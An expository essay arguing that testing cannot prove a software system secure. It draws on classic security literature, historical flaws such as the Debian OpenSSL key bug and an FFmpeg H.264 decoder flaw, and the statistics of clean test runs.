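# Why testing cannot establish that a software or AI system is secure

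## What does it mean for a system to be secure?

Computer security is the part of engineering concerned with protecting information and keeping computer systems working as their owners want, despite deliberate misuse. MIT teaches its security students that a system is secure if it achieves some property despite attacks by adversaries. These properties usually fall under confidentiality, integrity and availability. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), one of the field's founding texts, similarly divided security violations into reading information without authority, changing it without authority, and preventing authorized users from using it. Its examples of the third kind include physical attacks, such as firing a bullet into the computer, as well as crashing the system.

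A claim that a system is secure covers everything an attacker might do, including things nobody has thought of yet. The thesis examined here is that testing cannot establish such a claim. A test shows only what happened on the inputs somebody tried, so however many tests a system passes, an attacker might still do something they did not cover.

### Things that must happen and things that must not

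A functional requirement specifies what a system must do, and an engineer can check it by making the system do it. A security property specifies what must never happen, whatever an attacker tries. For an encrypted telephone, "the phone places calls" is a functional requirement, which a tester can check by dialing a number and seeing whether somebody answers. "Nobody can listen in" is a security property. In *Why Computers Are Insecure*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1999) uses this example to show that a tester can make and receive calls, try to eavesdrop and fail, and still not know whether the phone is secure, because he may only have failed for lack of skill.

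*Security in the Real World* (Schneier, 1999) compares testing a word processor's print function with testing a file encryptor. To test printing, you plug in a printer, press the button and look at the page. To test the encryptor, you encrypt a file, see that it turns to gibberish, and decrypt it to get the original back. This doesn't show that the encryptor is secure, because a weak cipher would pass the same test. The difference matters only when someone tries to recover the file without the key, which the test doesn't include. *Why Cryptography Is Harder Than It Looks* (Schneier, 1997) makes the same point about a safe, which may open to the right combination and still be easy for a safecracker to open.

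Teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2018) illustrate the contrast with one file. "Katrina can read grades.txt" is easy to check by having Katrina open the file. "Katrina cannot read grades.txt" is harder to check, because even if she tries and fails, she might still change the file's permissions, find a backup copy, or intercept the data as it crosses the network. Saltzer and Schroeder had already shown how such a question leads to further ones. To find out whether a user named O'Hara could access file X, one checks whether O'Hara has permission, then whether O'Hara can change the permissions, then whether O'Hara can change who may change the permissions, and so on. These routes all use the permission system as designed, and flaws in that system add others.

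Let $A$ be the set of all the things an attacker might do. "The system is secure" means that no $a$ in $A$ produces the forbidden outcome. One $a$ that produces it refutes the claim. An $a$ that does not produce it confirms the claim only for that $a$, and a thousand such results are evidence about the rest of $A$ only if there is some reason to think that the untried actions behave like the tried ones. "The phone can place a call" has a different logical form. It means that at least one attempt succeeds, so one success proves it.

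Functional requirements, like security requirements, can be claims about all cases. A buyer wants a phone that places calls every time, and no number of test calls can prove that it will. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the same point about programs in general when he said that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Functional testing still works in practice because people know roughly how customers will use the product. Testers can sample the ordinary numbers and places that customers call from, and a fault that occurs once in ten million calls will rarely affect them. An attacker who knows about the fault, however, can trigger it at will.

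Saltzer and Schroeder called the prevention of all unauthorized use "a negative kind of requirement", and thought it hard to prove that a system meets one, because the proof has to show that the designers anticipated every possible threat. They therefore warned that designers who concentrate on protection mechanisms that are logically impossible to defeat may come to trust the whole system because one part is strong. They also concluded that ordinary use will not reveal mistakes in the protection, since ordinary users do not try improper ways in. For this reason they wanted people to inspect the protective code line by line, and wanted designs small enough to make that feasible. They reported that every penetration exercise against the general-purpose systems of the day had succeeded. This is good evidence about the systems of 1975, but also that people who look for flaws can find them, so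 the thesis should not be stated so strongly that it denies this.

### Secure against whom?

A definition of security has to limit which attacks count, because no system can withstand everything an attacker might do. An encrypted phone can't keep a call private from an eavesdropper who swaps it for a doctored copy or hides in the room. The threat model sets these limits by stating assumptions about who attacks, what they can reach and what they want. In 1997 Schneier described security in terms of what the system protects, from whom, and for how long. Another set of MIT course notes defines security as the threat model and the goal together, so calling a system secure means nothing until both are specified. The goal can include a number, as in the notes' example of a cash machine where an attacker can pass for a customer with probability at most 1 in 10,000, about the chance of guessing a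 four-digit PIN on the first try.

In the 1999 talk, Schneier used a house as his example. Its doors and windows may be secure, but a thief might find the key, and a gang of art thieves in California got into houses by cutting through the walls with a chainsaw. Whether a house is secure depends on who might try to break in and what is inside, so checking the doors and windows cannot settle it. He also gave a software example. Suppose that PGP, a program for encrypting e-mail, is perfect. An attacker who can install a hidden keystroke recorder on the user's computer will still capture the passphrase. "PGP is secure" is therefore true if the attacker can only intercept messages and false if he can tamper with the user's computer, even though the code is the same in both cases.

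A threat model can also be wrong, in which case a system can pass every test its designers thought of and still fail. In *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson surveyed how retail banking systems had failed. The designers had prepared for codebreakers, but most of the frauds came from implementation errors and bad management.

One British bank, for instance, wanted its cash machines to keep working at night while the mainframes were busy, so it stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip, where the machine could check it on its own. A criminal with a card encoder found that, without breaking the encryption, he could change the account number on his own card to somebody else's, type his own PIN, and withdraw the other person's money. The machine accepted correct PINs and refused wrong ones, as any acceptance test would have found. The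 designers had not tied the PIN to the account, and had not imagined that a customer would rewrite his card.

### Murphy's computer and Satan's

Other engineers have negative requirements too. A bridge must not fall and a drug pump must not deliver a fatal dose, and engineers still consider tests of them useful. But safety engineers guard against faults that happen by accident, while security engineers must guard against faults that an attacker chooses.

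The cash-machine fraud comes from *Programming Satan's Computer*, a 1995 paper by Anderson and Needham about this difference. The paper deals with cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which computers prove to each other who they are. These protocols are hard to design correctly, even though they may have only two to five messages, because an opponent who may control the network can read, alter, hold back or replay the messages. The designer is in effect programming a computer that gives subtly wrong answers at the worst possible moment. Anderson and Needham called it Satan's computer, and Schneier borrowed the phrase.

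Their most telling example was a protocol that Needham himself had published in 1978 with Michael Schroeder, who had written about negative requirements three years earlier. In simplified form, Alice sends Bob a new random number, encrypted so that only Bob can read it. Bob sends that number back with one of his own, encrypted so that only Alice can read them. Alice returns Bob's number, and Bob concludes that he is talking to Alice. Suppose Alice then starts a conversation with Charlie, who is dishonest. Charlie decrypts her first message, encrypts it again for Bob and forwards it as if it came from her. Bob's reply is encrypted for Alice, so Charlie cannot read it, but he can forward it to her. She takes it for Charlie's reply, decrypts it and sends back Bob's number, encrypted for Charlie. Charlie sends the number to Bob, who now believes that Charlie is Alice.

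Alice and Bob followed the rules throughout. The protocol works every time between honest parties, so no amount of ordinary use would have exposed the problem. Seventeen years passed before Gavin Lowe pointed out the attack. Another protocol in the paper, proposed by Denning and Sacco, had a flaw that went unnoticed for twelve years. The 1978 protocol needed only a simple repair, which was to put the parties' names in the messages.

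An adversary also makes the probabilities that safety engineers rely on less useful. If a disaster needs a rare combination of inputs, and testing and experience suggest that it comes up once in a million uses, a safety engineer can weigh that probability against the harm and perhaps accept the risk. Anderson (2020), in *Assurance and Sustainability*, a chapter of his textbook, observed that this is little reassurance if an opponent can produce the combination deliberately. His example is a decision by the US Food and Drug Administration about infusion pumps, which drip drugs into hospital patients. After hackers showed that they could change the dose on several models of one pump over wifi, the agency told hospitals to stop using it. It issued no such advisory about more than 300 other models with confusing controls, although accidents with infusion pumps kill several thousand Americans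 a year and the hackers had killed nobody. The decision looks perverse as a ranking of harms, and Anderson clearly thought so. It is more defensible as reasoning about evidence, because the death rate from confusing controls predicts next year's deaths fairly well, while a record of no deaths from hacking predicts very little once the method is public.

The line between safety and security is blurring because cars and medical devices now go online, and a stranger may be able to trigger a safety fault in one of them remotely. By 2017, Anderson and his Cambridge colleagues had merged their first-year teaching of the two subjects.

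### Flaws, tests and grounds for belief

A vulnerability, or security flaw, is a flaw that an attacker can use to make a system break a security property. If the system's maker does not yet know of it, it is a zero-day. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists eighteen definitions of *vulnerability*. The broadest covers any software error that causes unintended behavior, which would make every bug a vulnerability. Most of the others require that somebody could exploit the weakness, and several mention a breach of the system's security policy. The narrower sense is the useful one here, because the question is whether the methods that find bugs also find the flaws attackers use.

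Three of those methods differ mainly in who or what supplies the inputs:

- In a beta test, the maker releases a nearly finished product to ordinary users, who report what goes wrong in normal use.
- In fuzzing, a program feeds the system very many generated inputs and watches for crashes. Okun and Fong, in *Fuzz Testing for Software Assurance*, describe the inputs as invalid, unexpected or random, and name Heartbleed as a flaw that the method can find. (Heartbleed, which became public in 2014, let outsiders read the memory of web servers.)
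- In red teaming, people or programs deliberately try to break the system. For conventional software the usual name is penetration testing, and one definition under NIST's *penetration testing* adds that the assessors typically work under specific constraints. Real attackers do not accept the same ones.

Any of the three can end in a clean result, meaning that it found nothing.

Assurance is the grounds for believing that a system has the security properties claimed for it. NIST's *security assurance* entry includes the phrase "grounds for justified confidence". The word "justified" matters because a vendor can be confident without good reason. Anderson defines assurance as an estimate of the likelihood that a system will not fail in a particular way, which makes it a matter of degree and ties it to a specific kind of failure. A clean test result may therefore add to assurance without establishing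 that the system is secure. How much it adds depends on how hard the testers looked and whether they looked for the right kinds of failure.

### A strong thesis and a weak one

Schneier makes both a strong and a weak claim about testing. The strong claim appears in his June 1999 talk, where he said, "No amount of beta testing will find a security flaw." He said that a thousand random people using a product for a month can tell you whether it works but not whether it is broken. *A Plea for Simplicity* (Schneier, 1999) repeated the claim that November and added the word "Ever". The weak claim is that testing finds flaws but cannot show that none remain. His 1997 essay puts both claims in one sentence without distinguishing them.

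Schneier did not believe the strong version literally. He told the June audience that experienced testers can discover security flaws, though neither easily nor quickly, and he did this work for a living. He had been more careful that April in his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, where he wrote that "normal" beta testing does not find these flaws, which stay undiscovered until someone explicitly looks for them (Schneier, 1999). This version is about what testers are looking for. It is an empirical generalization and probably has exceptions, since a beta user can find a security flaw by accident.

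The weak version applies more widely, because it covers skilled attackers as well as ordinary users. Schneier applied it to his own trade. In the essay with the encrypted phone, he recommended expert review of the whole product, from specification to operations, as the only reasonable way to "test" security, but conceded that such a review cannot show that the product is secure. He added that a review of version 1.0 tells you little about version 1.1. He thought the ordinary cycle of building, testing and repairing was useless for security, but his concession limits that criticism, because expert review also cannot show that there are no flaws, even though it finds more of them.

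A single security flaw found by a beta tester in normal use is enough to refute the strong version as worded. The useful question is then how often beta testers find such flaws. The weak version fails for a particular system if somebody can try every action the threat model allows, or can give a sound reason why the untried actions must turn out like the tried ones. For example, if a lock has a thousand combinations and a thief can only turn the dial, a tester can try every combination in an afternoon.

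## Why do functional tests and beta users miss security flaws?

A test can expose a flaw only if the tester supplies an input that triggers it and then notices that the result is wrong. In ordinary use, one of these often doesn't happen. A flaw in the video software FFmpeg lasted sixteen years because nobody supplied the right input. A flaw in Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, produced wrong results all the time but lasted twenty months because the results looked fine.

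### An input that ordinary use never supplies

FFmpeg is a free library for encoding and decoding video, and nearly every major service that handles video relies on it. Researchers have fuzzed it heavily and written papers on the best ways to fuzz it. In 2026, staff at the AI company Anthropic used their model Claude Mythos Preview to look for vulnerabilities in FFmpeg, and it found a flaw in the decoder for H.264, one of the most common video formats. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) explains how the flaw works.

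H.264 divides each frame of a video into slices, which consist of blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. While decoding, FFmpeg smooths the edges between neighboring blocks and sometimes has to check whether they belong to the same slice, so it keeps a table with the slice number of every block. Each entry in the table has 16 bits and can hold a number from 0 to 65,535. FFmpeg first fills the whole table with 65,535, which marks a position that belongs to no slice. The table also has one spare entry per row, for a position just outside the picture, and these entries always keep the marker.

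FFmpeg counts the slices in a separate 32-bit variable with no upper limit. Real video has a handful of slices per frame, so the count never comes near 65,535, the number that marks a spare entry. But an attacker can build a frame with 65,536 slices, one of which has that number. When the decoder compares that slice's number with a spare entry, they match, so it treats a position outside the picture as a neighbor in the same slice. It then writes data outside the reserved memory, and the program crashes.

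An ordinary video would not trigger this flaw. If every slice contains at least one block, a frame with 65,536 slices has at least 16.8 million pixels, about twice as many as a 4K frame, and even then the encoder would have to put nearly every block in its own slice. The marker dates from 2003 and was a harmless oddity until a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. According to the change log of FFmpeg (2026), a small fix now makes the decoder reject any slice number of 65,535 or more.

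Carlini and colleagues don't consider the flaw critical, because it lets an attacker write only a few bytes in the wrong place, and they think a working attack would be hard to build. The case is therefore better evidence of what testing can miss than of how dangerous the flaw is.

### Running a line of code is not the same as testing it

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced a wider effort to find such flaws, adds that automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. Anthropic doesn't explain how it arrived at this number, but the point would hold for any large number. Comparing a slice number with a table entry gives the right answer for every slice number that occurs in real video. If all five million runs came from frames with fewer than a hundred slices, they tried fewer than a hundred different slice numbers.

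Programmers often measure how thorough their tests are by code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests have run. Low coverage is bad news, since a test can't find a fault in a line that it never runs. High coverage is much weaker as good news. To detect a fault, a test has to run the faulty code, run it with values that make it go wrong, and end in a result that somebody or something recognizes as wrong:

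$$P(\text{detect}) = P(\text{run}) \times P(\text{go wrong} \mid \text{run}) \times P(\text{notice} \mid \text{go wrong})$$

Coverage measures only the first factor, which was about as high as it can be in the FFmpeg case. The last factor was also high, because fuzzers commonly run programs with AddressSanitizer, a tool that reports writes outside the proper memory. But the middle factor was close to zero, so the product was too.

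Fuzzing is meant to raise the middle factor by trying strange inputs, and it often does. But the most common way to guide a fuzzer again relies on coverage. The fuzzer makes small random changes to an input and keeps the changed version for further changes only if it makes some part of the program run in a new way. AFL, one of the best-known fuzzers, also counts how often each part runs, but it groups the counts into coarse ranges, the highest of which is 128 or more. It therefore treats going from 200 slices to 300 as no progress, and nothing guides the search toward 65,536.

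A person or an AI model can find the flaw more directly by reading the code. They can notice that one variable has 16 bits and the other 32, ask what happens when the count reaches the marker, and work out which video would make that happen. Carlini and colleagues say their model works in roughly this way, forming a hypothesis from the code and then running the program to check it.

### When nothing looks wrong

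Deciding whether an FFmpeg test had failed was easy, because a crash is a failure whatever the program was supposed to do. Detecting other failures requires a better test oracle, which is the means of deciding whether a test's outcome was right. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), an essay by a researcher who tests compilers (programs that turn source code into something a computer can run), describes the oracle problem. Naive random inputs are easy to produce, but it is hard to know whether the compiler's output for a given input is correct.

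Functional tests and beta users are especially likely to miss security flaws, because an insecure system may still give its users exactly what they wanted. Debian includes OpenSSL, a library that generates, among other things, the secret keys web servers use to prove their identity. To keep attackers from guessing these keys, OpenSSL gathers unpredictable data from the computer into a pool and derives its random numbers from that. In 2006 a Debian maintainer traced a flood of warnings from Valgrind, a tool that checks programs for memory errors, to two lines in this part of OpenSSL. Cox (2008) reports in *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco* that the maintainer asked on the OpenSSL mailing list whether he could remove the lines, got two encouraging replies, and removed them.

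One of the removed lines put the unpredictable data into the pool. Without it, almost the only thing that varied was the process ID, a number that the operating system gives to each running program, and those systems had only about 32,768 possible values for it. Debian shipped the change in September 2006. Weimer (2008), in *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator*, announced the flaw for Debian on May 13, 2008, and credited Luciano Bello with finding it.

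Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues (2009) calculated in *When Private Keys are Public* that only 294,912 keys of any given size were possible across three kinds of computer and three starting conditions. An attacker can generate the full list in hours to days, then look up any affected server's secret key by matching its public key. The paper's survey of more than 50,000 web servers, which began a few days after the announcement, found 751 with keys from the list.

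These keys would have passed any functional test, because they had the right length and encrypted and decrypted messages correctly. Cox told a reader that the generator would also have passed any randomness test he could imagine that ran within a single process. Each key looked random on its own, but two people generating keys on different machines had a good chance of getting the same one.

A test could have exposed the flaw in Debian's key generator. One reader later suggested generating 100,000 keys and analyzing them statistically. If each key came from a new process on the same kind of machine, some keys would have had to repeat, because only about 32,768 were possible. About 200 such machines making one key each would have had an even chance of producing a match, if their process IDs were spread evenly. A working generator would practically never produce a match, so a single one would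 have shown that something was wrong. The test would have been easy to run, but no one thought to compare keys that had each passed inspection. Debian's existing tools didn't help either, because the maintainer had made the faulty change to satisfy a testing tool, which then reported fewer problems.

Researchers have found some ways around the oracle problem that also work by comparing results. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* describes one for databases. In the query language SQL, any condition is true, false or unknown for each row of a table. A tester can ask for the true rows, the false rows and the unknown rows separately, and then for all the rows with no condition. If the three groups together don't match the full list, the database has a bug, and the tester has found it without knowing the correct answer to any of the queries. But an oracle like this catches only violations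 of the rule it is based on, and somebody has to think of that rule.

Most automated testing does without one. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) examined 1,068 fuzz drivers, the small programs that connect a fuzzer to the code it tests, from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. It found that 63.9% had no oracle of their own and relied on crashes, while only 18.9% checked whether the code had done its job correctly. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the weak points of web browsers, similarly reports that most fuzzers rely on tools that detect memory errors and cannot detect errors of logic. (The title is short for "systematization of knowledge", a common label for surveys in this field.)

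Oracles designed for security are rarer still. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) compared twelve systems that use the results of earlier tests to choose the next ones, and found such oracles in only two. The others detect a security flaw only if it causes a crash or some other visible failure. A flaw that lets an attacker log in without a password usually causes no such failure, because the program processes the login as a normal, successful one.

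### How many flaws make no noise?

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has an AI system called NOVA that reads a project's source code, looks for possible vulnerabilities, writes a working demonstration of each, and reruns the demonstration in a clean environment. *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst* (Zou, 2026) reported in August that NOVA had analyzed 3,915 open-source projects in two months and confirmed 14,090 vulnerabilities, only 85 of which matched anything in public records.

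Memory errors and faulty calculations, which fuzzers are best at finding, made up 557 of these, or 4.0%. Flaws that let an attacker exhaust a system's resources or knock it offline bring the total to 1,121, or 8.0%. The other 92% included many flaws in how programs decide who may do what, and flaws that let an outsider run code or reach files and services that should be off limits. A program with such a flaw keeps running normally.

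The 8% is the share of NOVA's findings, not of all security flaws, that fuzzers can find, and it depends heavily on which projects the team chose. About 98% of those projects were written in Go, JavaScript or TypeScript, languages designed to prevent most memory errors. Only 39 were in C or C++, where memory errors are common, and Zou found that memory and resource errors dominated in those projects. Developers had also had years to use fuzzers to find and fix the flaws that fuzzers detect well, at least in the well-known projects. Zou reports that OSS-Fuzz had helped find and fix more than 10,000 vulnerabilities by August 2023.

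Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* points out other limits. Unit 42 named none of the affected projects, published no entries in the public catalog of vulnerabilities, and did not say when it had told the maintainers. More than half of the findings came from fewer than a hundred projects, so the total reflects some large applications more than open-source software in general. Palo Alto Networks also sells protection against the kinds of attack the study describes.

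The study's main limitation here is that it doesn't name the projects, so outsiders can't look up how anyone had tested them before. Some may have had excellent tests and others none. The study is good evidence that released software contains large numbers of flaws that don't cause crashes, but it can't show how many of them a competent functional tester had looked for and missed.

### Behavior that nobody specified

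Testers usually work from a specification. A functional test checks that the program does something the specification describes, so functional testing is good at finding missing behavior. Many security flaws are extra behavior that the specification doesn't mention. The program does everything it should, but nobody writes a test for the extra behavior because it isn't in the specification.

Suppose a web server's specification requires it to return documents from a public folder when visitors ask for them by name. A tester asks for "report.pdf" and gets it, then asks for a document that doesn't exist and gets an error message. Both results are correct. But in a file name, two dots and a slash mean "go up one folder", so a visitor who asks for "../passwords.txt" may get a private file from outside the public folder. Security engineers call this flaw path traversal. It was one of the two most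 prominent types of flaw Zou found in programs written in Go, a language often used for software that serves files.

Code coverage can't reveal this flaw even in principle, because it measures only which existing lines the tests run. The server opens the file with the name it received, as the programmer intended, but the programmer never wrote a check on the name. Tests could run every line of the program, and the coverage report would not show that the check is missing.

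Good testers write tests for misuse as well as for use, but somebody has to think of the forbidden outcome first. Once somebody has thought of the two dots, the test takes a minute to write. Testers can also build an oracle by planting a file outside the public folder and raising an alarm whenever the server reads it. The alarm works even for disguised versions of the trick that the tester has never heard of, but the tester still had to think of forbidding reads outside the folder. This is Saltzer and Schroeder's difficulty with negative requirements, except that the tester has to anticipate the threat instead of the designer.

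Some forbidden outcomes don't appear in a program's results. *SoK* (2026), a survey of hardware fuzzing, describes how testers compare a new processor with a reference model of what each instruction should do. The comparison shows when the processor computes a wrong answer, but if the model doesn't include timing, it may miss secrets leaking through the time the processor takes to compute a correct one.

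The extra behavior may also be deliberate. Cox's *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security* describes a 1974 US Air Force report on the Multics operating system that considered how someone might hide a tiny change in its innermost part. The changed system would let a program read or write any location in protected memory when given one very unlikely input, and would otherwise behave as the manual described. A tester working from the manual would have no reason to try that input.

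### Ordinary users who stumbled on a flaw

Ordinary use sometimes reveals security flaws, so Schneier's claim that no amount of beta testing will find one is too strong. In January 2019 a fourteen-year-old in Arizona was setting up a group call with friends on FaceTime, Apple's video-calling service. While one friend's phone was still ringing, he added another person to the call and found that he could hear the first friend, who had not answered. Anyone who knew the trick could use an iPhone to eavesdrop on its owner. His mother spent more than a week trying to get Apple's attention. Apple switched off group calls on January 28, after the flaw had become public, and released a fix in February.

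In 2014, a five-year-old in San Diego had done something similar. He wanted to play on his father's Xbox account, mistyped the password, filled the next screen with spaces, and got in. Microsoft fixed the flaw and listed him among the security researchers it thanked that month. Both boys found their flaws after release, but they were doing what beta users do, so the strong claim is false as worded.

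People with far more expertise than most beta users have also stumbled on flaws while using software for their own purposes. Bello found the Debian flaw because he needed a lot of prime numbers and was surprised to get duplicates, as he explained in a chat that one of Cox's readers quoted. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, noticed that the program handling remote logins on his Debian machine was using more processing power than usual. He investigated and found that somebody had planted a back door in liblzma, a compression library that the login program loaded. The tampered library had so far reached mainly pre-release versions of Linux, so Freund was in effect a beta tester when he found one of the most serious flaws in years.

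In all these cases the flaw produced a symptom that a person could notice without looking for it, such as a voice on an unanswered phone or a slow login. Users' expectations served as the test oracle. The trigger was also close to normal use, such as adding a friend to a call. When either condition fails, more users don't help much. A billion people could watch videos for years without triggering the FFmpeg flaw, because it takes a frame with 65,536 slices, which normal use doesn't produce. Each Debian user who generated one key would have seen nothing wrong with it.

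Users who notice a symptom may still miss the flaw. *I discovered the Debian OpenSSL bug* (2024) is by a system administrator who saw the effects of the Debian flaw in 2007, many months before it was announced. Over half of the virtual machines he had set up with the new version of Debian had the same key for remote logins. He couldn't reproduce the problem. His setup script ran the same sequence of programs each time, so the key generator always got the same process ID, but the extra commands he ran while investigating changed the ID and therefore the key. He replaced the duplicate keys and moved on, and realized what he had seen only when he read Debian's announcement in 2008.

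His story is also a reason to be careful in estimating how often ordinary use turns up security flaws. The successes become news, while a user who notices something odd and ignores it usually leaves no record, so the famous cases don't show the rate. They support Schneier's more cautious April 1999 statement, that normal beta testing doesn't find security flaws, if it is read as a rule with exceptions. The exceptions are mostly flaws that an ordinary person can trigger by accident and recognize, and attackers can exploit the others.

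## Could enough tests show that no flaw is left?

Automated tools ran FFmpeg's faulty line five million times without catching the flaw. For some small programs, far fewer than a trillion runs are enough for a tester to conclude that no flaw is left. For most programs, extra tests only lower the estimate of how often the program fails, and an attacker doesn't care how often it fails for other people.

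### Trying every input

Dijkstra concluded from arithmetic that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) described a computer at his university in Eindhoven with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit whole numbers. There are $2^{54}$ such pairs, about 18 million billion. At some tens of microseconds per multiplication, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. In a lecture, *On the reliability of programs*, he put the figure at 30,000 years.

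The multiplier would perform only a tiny fraction of those multiplications in its lifetime, but nobody knew in advance which ones programs would use, so the engineers needed all of them to be right. Dijkstra thought testing a sample gave poor evidence that they were, because whole classes of critical cases could go untested.

Modern hardware could finish the test in his example. At a billion multiplications a second, one machine would take about seven months, and a thousand machines would take five hours. But each extra bit of input doubles the number of cases. Modern processors multiply pairs of 64-bit numbers, and there are $2^{128}$ such pairs, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. Testing them all at a billion a second would take about $10^{22}$ years. Even a billion machines would need several hundred times the age of the universe. Each of these pairs is only 16 bytes of input, and programs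 that play video read files of millions of bytes.

Dijkstra's remark is too strong when there are few possible inputs. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that a tester can prove a function with a finite set of inputs correct by trying them all. A function that takes one 32-bit number has 4.3 billion possible inputs, which would take about four seconds to test at a billion a second. A tester can also limit the claim to the inputs tested. The essay's example is a function that works on dates, which a tester could certify for every date within 10,000 years of today by checking about 7.3 million cases.

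Testing every possible input is a proof only if the tester can recognize the right answer in every case and the result depends only on the input. If the function also reads the clock or remembers earlier calls, the clock and the memory count as inputs too, which multiplies the number of cases.

Dijkstra was talking about a mechanism that the tester treats as a black box, checking only its outputs for given inputs. He thought the solution was to examine the structure and argue from it that if certain cases work, the others must too. Suppose a program treats every number below 100 one way and every other number another way. Someone who has read it carefully needs only a few tests. Most of the confidence then comes from the reasoning, and if the reader has misunderstood the program, passing those tests does not show that the other cases work.

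### Three divided by the number of tests

A tester who can't try everything can still try a random sample. Suppose the program fails on a random input with probability $p$, and the tester draws $n$ inputs independently. The chance that all of them succeed is $(1-p)^n$. To find out how large $p$ could be without making a clean run surprising, set that chance to 5% and solve:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

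After $n$ clean trials, the tester can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the underlying bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to tests of AI models. A tester needs 299 clean trials to rule out a failure rate of 1% at this confidence level.

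The 95% means that a program with a failure rate above the limit would have produced a clean run less than one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that this program has a 95% chance of having a failure rate below the limit, because that chance also depends on how reliable the program was likely to be before anyone tested it. The limit never reaches zero, and even a million clean tests are compatible with a program that fails three times in a million.

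### A billion hours without a failure

Three failures in a million would be acceptable for most software, but not for the most critical systems on an airliner. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, discussed the best-known requirement for civil aircraft, fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per hour of operation. They cited a calculation that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it exactly would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years. The requirement formally excluded software faults, but Littlewood and Strigini saw no good reason to exempt software when engineers quantified every other risk.

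By the rule of three, a tester who wants 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below $10^{-9}$ per hour needs about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli made a similar calculation at NASA in the early 1990s, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, for a target ten times stricter: one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just met this target would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average, and testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

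Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a clean run. For somebody who starts out knowing nothing about the system and has watched it for $t_0$ hours without a failure, they derived

$$P(\text{no failure in the next } t \text{ hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is one half, and the chance of another 9,000 is one tenth. To have an even chance of a billion more, the observer must already have seen a billion failure-free hours.

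Engineers usually know something about a system before testing it, such as the record of the team that built it. But Littlewood and Strigini found that nearly all the confidence had to come from this prior belief. Someone who wants to conclude, after only 1,000 hours of testing, that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure essentially has to believe that before the tests begin.

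Fixing faults as they appear improves the system but doesn't make the improvement much easier to measure. Littlewood and Strigini looked at test data from a command-and-control system whose developers fixed each fault they found. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Common faults show up and get fixed early, so the remaining ones are rarer, and each repair takes longer to reach and improves the system less. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from one program's record of repairs to estimate when it would meet the aircraft target. The trend suggested that 23 bugs had to be removed, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

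Another hope was to have separate teams write the same program and use the majority output. If each of three versions fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion, so modest testing of each version would seem to justify a very strong claim about the combined system. Butler and Finelli pointed to an experiment that undermined the assumption of independence. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for every team, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

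These results don't set a fixed limit on what testing can measure. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a month, and a test of one input takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough even for the aircraft target. Few real-time systems are that slow, but an emergency shutdown system for a nuclear reactor also acts only rarely. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that people had wrongly credited them with numerical limits, and that much faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt is then about the test equipment and the test oracle. If the oracle wrongly passes some type of failure, three billion simulated emergencies with no reported failures provide no evidence about that type.

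### The attacker chooses the input

All these calculations assume that future inputs will resemble the test inputs. Littlewood and Strigini explicitly required test cases to be statistically representative of real use, and they knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another.

Let $D$ be the probability distribution from which the tester draws inputs, and let $F$ be the set of inputs that make the system break a security property. Assuming the oracle recognizes such a break, $n$ clean tests give, with 95% confidence,

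$$D(F) \le \frac{3}{n}$$

where $D(F)$ is the chance that a random draw from $D$ lands in $F$. An attacker has a distribution of his own, $A$. Once he knows a single member of $F$, he can send it every time, and then $A(F) = 1$ however small $D(F)$ is. The only safe case is that $F$ is empty, and no finite number of clean random tests can establish that.

A program might break only when one 32-bit field in its input has one particular value. A random test then has a one in 4.3 billion chance of hitting that value. After a million random tests, the tester will almost certainly have seen no failures and can correctly state that the failure rate is below three in a million. An attacker who has found the value can still break the program on the first attempt.

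Many of a system's faults may almost never show up. Littlewood and Strigini cited data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Not all such faults are vulnerabilities, but the data suggest that a system could have many security flaws that almost never appear by accident.

The bound still has some value against an attacker, who has to find a member of $F$ before using it. If the attacker draws from the same distribution as the tester, and the failure rate is at most $3/n$, they should expect to need at least $n/3$ tries. A long run of tests without a failure is therefore evidence that this kind of search takes many tries, but attackers can search in other ways.

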